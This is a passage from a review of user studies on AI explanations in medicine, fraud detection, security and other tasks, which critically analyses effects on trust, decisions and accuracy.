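Explanation format significantly affected time, effort and trust, but not accuracy. The researchers had predicted that doctors would trust the decision tree most and highlighted text least. But highlighted text got the highest trust rating and the most votes, partly because doctors were used to it. It also took more mental effort than the tree or the table.

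The accuracy result is weak evidence on whether formats matter because of a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to rise much further. The doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They made about 31 errors in 880 decisions, so even a perfect format could have improved accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. A format that cut the errors from 8 to 4 would have produced a significant difference at most about one time in five. Chu and colleagues warn that their accuracy measure may have been insensitive for this reason. They had calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but that calculation doesn't help if the cases are too easy for the effect to appear.

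The ceiling effect also casts doubt on some of the statistics. Chu and colleagues report that none of their measures departed substantially from a normal distribution. But the 22 doctors made only six errors with the decision tree, so at least 16 of them must have scored 100%, which is far from a normal distribution. The trust ratings for the reliable AI are similarly odd. They averaged 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if nearly every score was a 5 or a 1.

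The timings are more informative. The decision tree was the fastest format when the AI was reliable, but when the AI was less reliable, doctors took 28 seconds longer per case with the tree and only 6 seconds longer with the table. Readers can quickly follow a tree's single path to the conclusion, but a doctor who doubts the conclusion may have to go back through the branches to find the mistake. Chu and colleagues likewise suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking. If they are right, a study that used only correct advice would have found the tree the most efficient format and missed its main drawback.

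The doctors must have rejected most of the wrong advice. Even if the less reliable AI was wrong in only one case out of five, it gave 88 wrong suggestions, but the doctors made only about 20 errors with it. To learn whether a format helps people catch mistakes, researchers need cases that are harder to solve without help. They can find these by testing possible cases on a few colleagues first and dropping those that everyone gets right.

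### Average effects and individual differences

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Estimating age from a single image leaves a lot of room for error, and none of the participants had training in doing it by eye, because sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart.

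The participants estimated the ages of fetuses without help in stage 1, with the AI's estimate in stage 2, and with the estimate and an explanation in stage 3, with at least a day between stages. The explanation consisted of heat maps and parts of earlier images that were similar according to the model. The reasoning was, for example, that a fetus is about 30 weeks old because it looks like another 30-week fetus.

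| Measure | Stage 1: no AI | Stage 2: estimate | Stage 3: estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own estimate (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (out of 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Only the rise in confidence between stages 2 and 3 was statistically significant, and at 0.06 points it was too small to matter. Trust may have fallen slightly.

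Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a participant moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. By this standard, they found more under-reliance than over-reliance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants would have done better to copy it every time. Higher acceptance would have improved their estimates in this study, but only because the model was so much more accurate than they were.

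Participants varied widely around the average improvement of 1.4 days. Six of the ten were more accurate with the explanation, two of them by 7.1 days, and four were less accurate, by as much as 4.6 days. One of these four commented that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error). No characteristic recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

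Nicolson and colleagues tested the change in error as if different people had taken part in each stage, and got a p-value of .6. A paired test on the ten published changes gives a p-value of about .35, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days. The study therefore can't rule out a useful average benefit.

It is also hard to tell how much of the individual variation the explanations caused, because people give slightly different answers whenever they repeat a task. The model's own errors had a standard deviation of 14.4 days. If a participant's errors varied as much, their average over 65 images would have a standard error of 1.8 days in each stage. Two participants changed by a day or less, which could easily be noise, but changes of 7 days probably are not. The explanations also always came last, after everyone had practiced twice. A second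 group that repeated stage 2 without explanations would have shown how much people change anyway.

### Help from the start or a check at the end

Experts can also use AI to check work they have already done. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested this with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain activity. Doctors use the number of arousals to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea, but scorers often disagree about where the arousals occur.

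The participants each scored about twelve hours of recordings, some by hand and some with an AI. The black-box version marked arousals without explanation. The transparent version also showed information such as the model's confidence and the parts of the signal that had influenced it. Participants had the AI's help either from the start or only as a quality check after they had finished scoring.

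Scorers did significantly better with the AI than alone, and they agreed with one another more. When used as a final check, the transparent version improved the scoring of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the black-box version. But transparency and checking at the end each made the work slower, and most of the eight participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

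This is the strongest result in favor of explanations among these studies, but it depends on the standard of accuracy. Kraft and colleagues compared the participants' marks with annotations from the dataset they had trained the AI on, so someone who adopts the AI's marks will tend to score well even where another group of experts would disagree. The researchers warn that one of their measures, the team's score divided by the AI's, may reflect trust or compliance instead of improvement. They also compared the marks with a consensus of human scorers, but only as a secondary check.

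The transparent version combined several kinds of information, so the study can't show which of them helped. A scorer might need only a confidence score to decide which events to look at again, without any explanation of why the model marked them.

### Reasons that people liked but did not act on

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan. The 16 participants (12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses) accepted or declined six suggestions without reasons and six with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", in randomized order. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

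The clinicians accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.69 out of 7 without reasons and 5.75 with them. Neither difference was significant, nor were any differences in the questionnaires on trust, explainability and user experience.

The evidence that participants liked the reasons comes from their spoken comments. Of the 49 comments on explanations in this part of the study, 32 were positive and four were negative, and several participants said that reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness. For example, when a moderator asked one participant whether the explanations had helped improve trust, the participant answered "Yes." Three participants had not noticed the explanations.

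The reasons did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people read the reasons instead of checking the plan themselves. Some shift was bound to happen, since the version with reasons had more text to read. But the plan is where a manager would discover that a change is unfair to a nurse or breaks a promise. If managers check the plan less and accept as many suggestions as before, they are more likely to accept a bad one.

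The researchers didn't define which suggestions a manager ought to accept, so equal acceptance could mean that the reasons had no effect or that their effects canceled out, such as by leading participants to accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones. Including one or two suggestions with a known flaw would have let the researchers distinguish these possibilities.

In another part of the study, participants read forecasts of staffing needs with and without a shaded band showing uncertainty. The band lowered their confidence from 5.00 to 3.94. When asked which days were most uncertain, many chose the day when the band was highest rather than widest. Much of the drop in confidence therefore seems to have come from confusion, which the confidence ratings alone would not have revealed. The drop would have been a success if participants had understood how uncertain the forecast was.

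### Written explanations and example images

The largest of these experiments, on skin conditions, is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The results reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

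The study was not a paired comparison of formats. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

- The basic version showed the AI's prediction and its confidence.
- The heat map also highlighted the areas of the image that had contributed to the prediction.
- The example images were similar pictures with the same diagnosis as the prediction.
- The written explanation, by the language model GPT-4V, gave reasons for the prediction in ordinary prose.

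The lay people looked at 12 pictures and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each version.

| Version | All pictures | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
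| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Example images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The four versions rank in the same order in every column. Written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, and example images had the second-largest effect in both cases. One would expect this pattern if the explanations simply made people follow the AI more. Written explanations did significantly more harm than the basic version (p = .035), although the overall differences between versions were not significant.

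Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right only half the time and people had followed it just as readily, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the basic version would have lowered it by about 3. Researchers can therefore make a persuasive format look good or bad by choosing how often the AI is right. Xu and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advice, so readers can work out what would happen with a better or worse model.

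The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 images of various skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by about 21 points. The basic version helped most (25.8 points) and written explanations least (17.7 points), with heat maps and example images in between. With only about 38 physicians per version, the difference between the basic version and written explanations was not significant.

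Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice had little effect on the physicians' accuracy with any version, and they conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. But the physicians may have had little accuracy to lose, since they started at around 11.5%. This would be a floor effect, the reverse of the ceiling effect in the lung study. Accuracy also doesn't capture all harm, because a physician who abandons one wrong diagnosis for the AI's equally wrong one has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

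To deal with the difference in difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and found more deferential students than physicians. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the label is imprecise, because someone who ignores the AI and fails every case the AI fails would also count as deferential. The definition also makes it unsurprising that deferential participants did worse before they saw the AI's advice.

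The one clear advantage of written explanations for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was almost zero without the AI (r = 0.08) and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order a test or ask a dermatologist, so this could matter in practice even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate. Among lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions made the match between confidence and accuracy worse.

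The researchers also varied whether participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice or saw it immediately. Final accuracy was similar either way. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. That difference is about four people in a group of 19, which is enough to justify further study but not yet a design rule for these tools.

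### Ratings, decisions and accuracy side by side

The table compares what happened to ratings, decisions and accuracy in the six recent studies.

| Study | n | Formats | Ratings | Decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | 63 | Result alone, with SHAP, with SHAP and clinical explanation | Trust, satisfaction and usability rose with each addition | Clinicians moved further towards the advice | No outcome |
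| Chu and colleagues | 22 | Decision tree, flowchart, table, highlighted text | Highlighted text most trusted, tree least effort | Flowchart slowest | 95.5% to 97.3%, no significant difference |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Estimate alone, with similar images and heat maps | Slightly more confidence, no significant change in trust | No significant change in weight of advice | Error 15.7 and 14.3 days, no significant difference |
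| Kraft and colleagues | 8 | AI marks with and without transparency | Seven would adopt the system, most preferred early help | Transparency took longer | About 30% better with transparency as a final check |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | 16 | Suggestions with and without reasons | Positive comments, no significant change in questionnaires or confidence | 4.44 and 4.50 of six suggestions accepted | No outcome for suggestions |
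| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 153 | Prediction alone, with heat map, example images or written explanation | Confidence matched accuracy better with written explanations | Little sign of harm from wrong advice | +25.8 points for prediction alone, +17.7 for written explanation, no significant difference |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 623 | Same four | Confidence matched accuracy worse when a written explanation was wrong | Followed the AI most with written explanations | +4.8 points for prediction alone, +7.7 for written explanation |

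When researchers measure the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately, the answer usually helps more. The sonographers' average error fell by 7.8 days when they saw the estimate and by another 1.4 days when they also saw the explanation. Lay people gained 4.8 points from the prediction alone and another 2.9 from a prose explanation, while physicians did at least as well without an explanation. Researchers who compared an explained AI only with no AI would attribute the whole improvement to the explanation.

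Explanations clearly increased acceptance of advice among the 63 clinicians but barely did so among the sonographers and ward managers. The small samples in the last two studies may partly explain the difference. The explanations also differed in how much they added to the advice. The clinical explanation interpreted the result in medical terms, while "reduction of overstaffing" described something managers could already see in the plan. The sonographers' heat maps highlighted parts of the skull that some of them could not relate to fetal age.

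The results on accuracy also differ, with only the sleep study finding a clear benefit for professionals. Its scorers could check the highlighted stretch of signal for an arousal themselves, whereas a physician who reads that a lesion has an irregular border still has to know which diseases cause one. Explanations may help experts most when they point to evidence the experts can check. However, the scorers may simply have come to agree more with the AI's training data. Comparing their marks with those of experts from another sleep laboratory would help distinguish between these explanations.

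## Experiments with fraud analysts, security analysts and inspectors

Fraud teams eventually learn which payments were fraudulent, often because the real cardholders dispute them. Researchers can therefore give analysts old payments and check whether each decision was correct, instead of only collecting ratings as the Rabobank study did.

### Three analysts and a real fraud model

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind with the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Three professional analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. At first they saw only the payment data. Later they also saw the model's risk score, and in the last stage they saw an explanation of the score as well.

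The researchers generated explanations with three feature-attribution methods: SHAP; LIME, which approximates the model around a single case with a simpler model; and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features in red or green, so analysts could not favor a method because of how it looked.

With the data alone, the analysts judged 62% of the payments correctly and took 59.5 seconds per payment. With the score, they took 44.6 seconds but judged only 51% correctly, which is close to chance because half the payments were fraudulent. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but this gain over the score alone was not significant. The drop from 62% to 51% was significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen.

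The analysts also rated the explanations. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and their decisions were also slowest with it. LIME's explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of them.

### The same analysts with a realistic task

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They argued that the 2021 experiment differed from real work in ways that could change the result. Half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with only about 15% of those analysts review at work. The analysts rejected at most about a quarter of the payments, as if they expected the usual rate, and so missed most of the fraud. They also could not escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague,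 as they can at work.

Accuracy was also a poor measure, because it counts a missed $1,000 fraud and a blocked $10 purchase as equal mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through the analysts' mistakes. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the payment, and that blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value on average, because many customers will use another card and most will come back. They also assumed that approving a legitimate purchase earns four times its value, including future purchases.

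Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn the retailer 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst misses eight frauds and blocks ten good customers, the retailer loses $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, or 9.4% of that maximum.

The researchers also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each condition.

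| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
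| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The researchers wanted another measure because accuracy can be misleading. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any row. But if all payments were the same size, that person would lose about 13% of possible revenue, a worse result than in any row.

This time, the score significantly raised accuracy and cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, because the researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation. Revenue hardly changed, because the score mainly reduced the number of wrongly blocked customers, the cheaper mistake.

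None of the explanations significantly improved any measure of performance over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Real explanations did no better than random features. Yet explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They chose the highest confidence rating for 24% of payments with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Revenue loss was also largest with LIME, although that difference could be due to chance.

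The analysts rated the available information much lower when it included placebo explanations, which showed random or irrelevant features, but their decisions were no worse than with real explanations. A study that collected only ratings would have correctly ranked real explanations above placebos, but it would not have shown that neither helped.

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions "drastically different" from those of the 2021 study, which they say found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Jesus and colleagues found no significant improvement in that study, so the two studies disagree less about explanations than that description suggests. The effect of the score changed most, lowering accuracy in the artificial task and raising it in the realistic one. The fraud rate is a plausible reason, but the researchers changed several things at once.

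In both studies, the analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order. In the later one, they approved 81% of payments with the score alone and 86% with the placebos, which came last. They also caught fewer frauds in every condition with an explanation than with the score alone. The explanations may have made the analysts less suspicious, or the analysts may have become more lenient as the study went on. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so some of the difference could also be noise.

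In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they used the explanations differently. One found them useful for deciding where to look, as long as they usually agreed with experience. Another ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster that way. The third read and double-checked them, and expected to get faster after learning to trust them. This checking may explain some of the lost time.

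The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against other data or their team's usual practice, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been. They also pointed out that real work includes regular feedback on their mistakes. The experiment gave them no feedback, so it can't show whether analysts would learn to use explanations better over several months.

### Eight versions of SHAP

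To compute SHAP values, developers must choose what to use in place of a feature that the calculation has not yet added. For a payment's amount, they could use zero, the average amount, or amounts from similar payments. Each choice can produce a different chart for the same alert. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters to the people who read the charts.

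The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though 18 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from private data on card fraud and four public datasets on credit, income and health in pregnancy, so even the professionals often judged cases outside their field.

All participants used the same interface, which showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four most important features, short sentences based on the chart, and the underlying data. The researchers varied only the SHAP version that generated the explanation, and some reviews had no explanation. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

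The results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. An odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants felt strongly confident in half of the cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean they felt strongly confident in 61% of cases with one. In the table, accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

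| Stand-in for a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from real cases, with missing features drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from real cases, with each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
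| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58, and these effects remain significant after a Holm correction for eight comparisons. Participants found explanations clearest when each feature was drawn separately, but this version did not significantly raise their confidence. They found the version based on zero the most confusing, and the typical review took 16% longer with it than with no explanation.

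A study that tested "SHAP" as a single method would miss these differences. Developers also can't use the usual automatic measures to choose among the versions. The version that did best on one such measure was among the three that participants found confusing. That measure gives higher scores to explanations that concentrate on few features, supposedly because they are easier to understand.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations risk causing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Their evidence that explanations increase confidence is good, but their accuracy estimates are too imprecise to give the conclusion strong support. For the explanation based on similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with it could be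 anywhere from 67% to 81%. So the explanation could still have improved accuracy modestly, which would justify some extra confidence.

Second, automation bias means following wrong advice, and the paper reports only overall accuracy for each condition. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, which suggests that they often followed it, but this was true in every condition. To show that explanations make automation bias worse, the researchers would need to compare how often people followed wrong scores with and without explanations.

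### Security alerts

Security analysts do similar work, sorting through alerts about possible attacks on a computer network, many of which are false alarms. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways for an AI assistant to explain its advice on such alerts. The assistant showed its confidence as a bar, gave a reason in two or three sentences, or described what would have changed its advice, for instance that an alert would matter less if its source were not on a list of known threats. A hybrid format showed the confidence bar and let users open a written reason.

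The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had checked the answer key.

| | Confidence bar | Written reason | What would change the advice | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
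| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental effort (out of 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (out of 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Unlike the fraud studies, this one found large and significant differences in accuracy. The two most accurate styles were also the most trusted, while written reasons were the fastest. The style that showed what would change the advice took the most effort, partly because users could move sliders to test other values.

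The gap between 65% and 82% is about 17 decisions out of 96, and it may not come from the styles. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but does not mention rotating the alerts between them, so one style may have had easier alerts. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI's advice was right, so the styles with higher accuracy may only have been more persuasive, as may have happened with lay people in the skin study. Every condition included an explanation, so the study can't show whether any style was better than the advice alone.

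The paper pools the results for analysts and students, so it does not show that professionals benefited. The pooling matters because Rajhans reports that novices tended to accept written reasons uncritically. The paper nevertheless recommends written reasons as the main style of explanation for junior analysts. It also measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, whether or not the AI's accuracy justifies it.

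*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with 13 people who had no experience as security analysts. The assistant suggested which information to look at for each alert, such as packet counts, and showed SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. When it made all its suggestions at once, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%, both significant. Results were mixed when people and the assistant took turns suggesting information.

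These non-experts stood in for professionals, who may already know where to look. The researchers also trained the assistant on simulated analysts because they had no records of real ones. The result is promising for training beginners, but the explanations came with the suggestions, so the explanations may have contributed little to the result.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

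The best evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from two preregistered experiments with images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

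Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a low score meant a likely defect or lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. Each person worked with only one version, so these were not paired studies.

The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of faultless items that they passed. Someone who passed everything would score 50%, no matter how rare defects were. The last two rows of the table show the average of the six questionnaire items on each of Davis's scales.

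| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Perceived usefulness (out of 7) | 5.05 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 5.21 |
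| Perceived ease of use (out of 7) | 4.87 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 5.40 |

With the heat map, balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the workers (p = .001) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (p = .01), and neither group took longer. 73% of the workers who had the heat map did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. These gains are large, and the participants were doing tasks close to their normal jobs. The comparison isolates the effect of the heat map because participants with and without it saw the same scores.

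The two groups seem to have improved for different reasons. The workers followed the AI more when it was right and overruled it more when it was wrong, so they had become better at telling the difference. The radiologists followed it more whether it was right or wrong. They found no more lesions but raised fewer false alarms, and they benefited overall because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. If it had been right only half the time and they had followed it just as readily, their share of correct answers would have risen by only about 1.4 points, compared with nearly 8 points for the workers under the same assumptions.

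The evidence on how workers respond to the AI's errors is limited, however, because the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards. Workers overruled it in 95 of 110 decisions about those five without the heat map and in 126 of 130 with it, but a different five might have given a different result.

Among the workers, balanced accuracy rose by nearly 8 points, but perceived usefulness rose by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. A researcher who had collected only usefulness ratings would have concluded that the heat map did not help. The study design may partly explain the small difference in ratings, because each worker saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. In a paired study, the same workers might well have rated the heat map higher.

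### Explanations that people can check

Like the highlighted signals in the sleep study, the heat maps may have helped the factory workers because people could check them. Every worker, with or without a heat map, had a reference picture of a faultless board. If the heat map highlighted a corner of the board, the worker could compare it with the reference picture and see whether a part was missing. The radiologists had no healthy X-ray of the same patient to compare with the highlighted area, so they still had to judge whether a faint shadow was a lesion.

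A fraud analyst can check even less. If SHAP shows that a new delivery address raised the score, the analyst can confirm that the address is new, but not that this customer's new address is a sign of fraud. The analyst could also already see the address on the screen. This would explain why real explanations helped no more than random ones, and why the analysts asked for reasons they could verify.

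There are other possible explanations for the difference between the studies:

- Domain knowledge seems to matter little. When Senoner and colleagues gave the factory task to 288 online workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the professionals. This fits the idea of checking, since anyone can compare two pictures.
- The heat map added information. The researchers stress that the AI was equally accurate with and without it, but the score alone didn't tell workers where to look. A plain box around the suspected defect might have worked just as well, in which case the benefit came from knowing the location, not from understanding the AI.
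- The fraud cases were harder. Analysts saw only payments that the model was unsure about, while the factory AI was right about 97.5% of the boards. An explanation of an uncertain score may have little to offer. But this can't explain why the workers also got better at overruling the AI.

Researchers could test the idea by giving some workers the heat map without the reference picture. If the workers' advantage comes from checking, this group should lose much of it on the boards that the AI gets wrong.

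An experiment on matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers offers some support. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second fraud study, describe it in a blog post about their research. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought they were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people without them. The researchers then highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's own work, without trying to explain the model. People did better with these highlights than with the standard highlights or no explanation. They could read both passages and judge whether the topics matched. The participants were not the conference organizers who normally do this job, so the result still needs to be tested with professionals.

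## Whether ratings predict performance

Choosing a format from ratings alone works only if people also make better decisions with the format they rate higher. Some researchers have tested this by collecting ratings from people and scoring the same people's decisions. Most participants were lay people.

### Photographs or ingredients

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of this kind. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and answered a question about the fat content of each. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers in two formats. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Both formats could expose a mistake. For example, when the AI misidentified churros with chocolate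 as sweet potato fries, the four photographs showed fries.

In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content of a meal and predicted what the AI would decide. This proxy task stands in for the real one but requires no decision about the meal itself. In the other experiment, 65 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice and explanations. Everyone in these two groups saw both formats, in counterbalanced order.

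| | Predicting the AI: photographs | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: photographs | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this format | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | – | – | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the photographs when they had to predict the AI's decisions and the ingredients when they made their own. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort, because predicting the AI requires studying its explanation, and participants found the photographs less demanding to study. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and follow the advice. A panel that only rates explanations is probably closer to the first situation, since its members' only task is to study the explanations. The format they rate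 highest may therefore not be the one they would prefer while working.

People who made their own decisions trusted the ingredient list more than the photographs, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they used it. The AI was wrong in only a quarter of cases, so overall accuracy differed little. It works out to about 74% with photographs and 73% with ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that ratings did not predict performance, but their two explanation formats provide only one comparison. Ratings and performance agreed in another comparison from the same experiment, where a separate group of 19 people who saw the AI's advice without explanations trusted it less than people who saw explanations (3.17 against 3.56) and were less accurate (68% against 74%). The difference in accuracy is less certain than its p-value of .02 suggests, because the analysis treated about 2,000 answers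 from 84 people as independent. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely, although graduate students may also differ from online workers. A preference stated while thinking aloud may therefore not hold when people work in silence.

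### Empty explanations

A harder test of ratings is whether people rate an explanation lower when it has no useful content. Researchers call such explanations placebic. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online workers. After a wrong move in practice, every worker saw the AI's recommended move. One group got no explanation. A second group got a placebic one, saying, for example, that the move was the most advantageous. A third group got one they could act on, saying, for example, that the move attacked the king and a rook at once.

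All three groups then solved new puzzles without help. Their scores, which were higher for fewer moves and faster solutions, averaged 0.110 with no explanation, 0.102 with empty explanations and 0.129 with actionable ones. Only the difference between empty and actionable explanations was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the AI, or in how much they thought the explanations had helped. The researchers analyzed only 208 of 371 test attempts, after removing those that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. If the explanations affected who finished, removing these attempts could have distorted the comparison.

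The same team's next experiment was larger and didn't need this filter. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose at what age imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security pensions. An empty explanation was that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. An actionable one included the reason, that people who live long gain from waiting for higher monthly payments.

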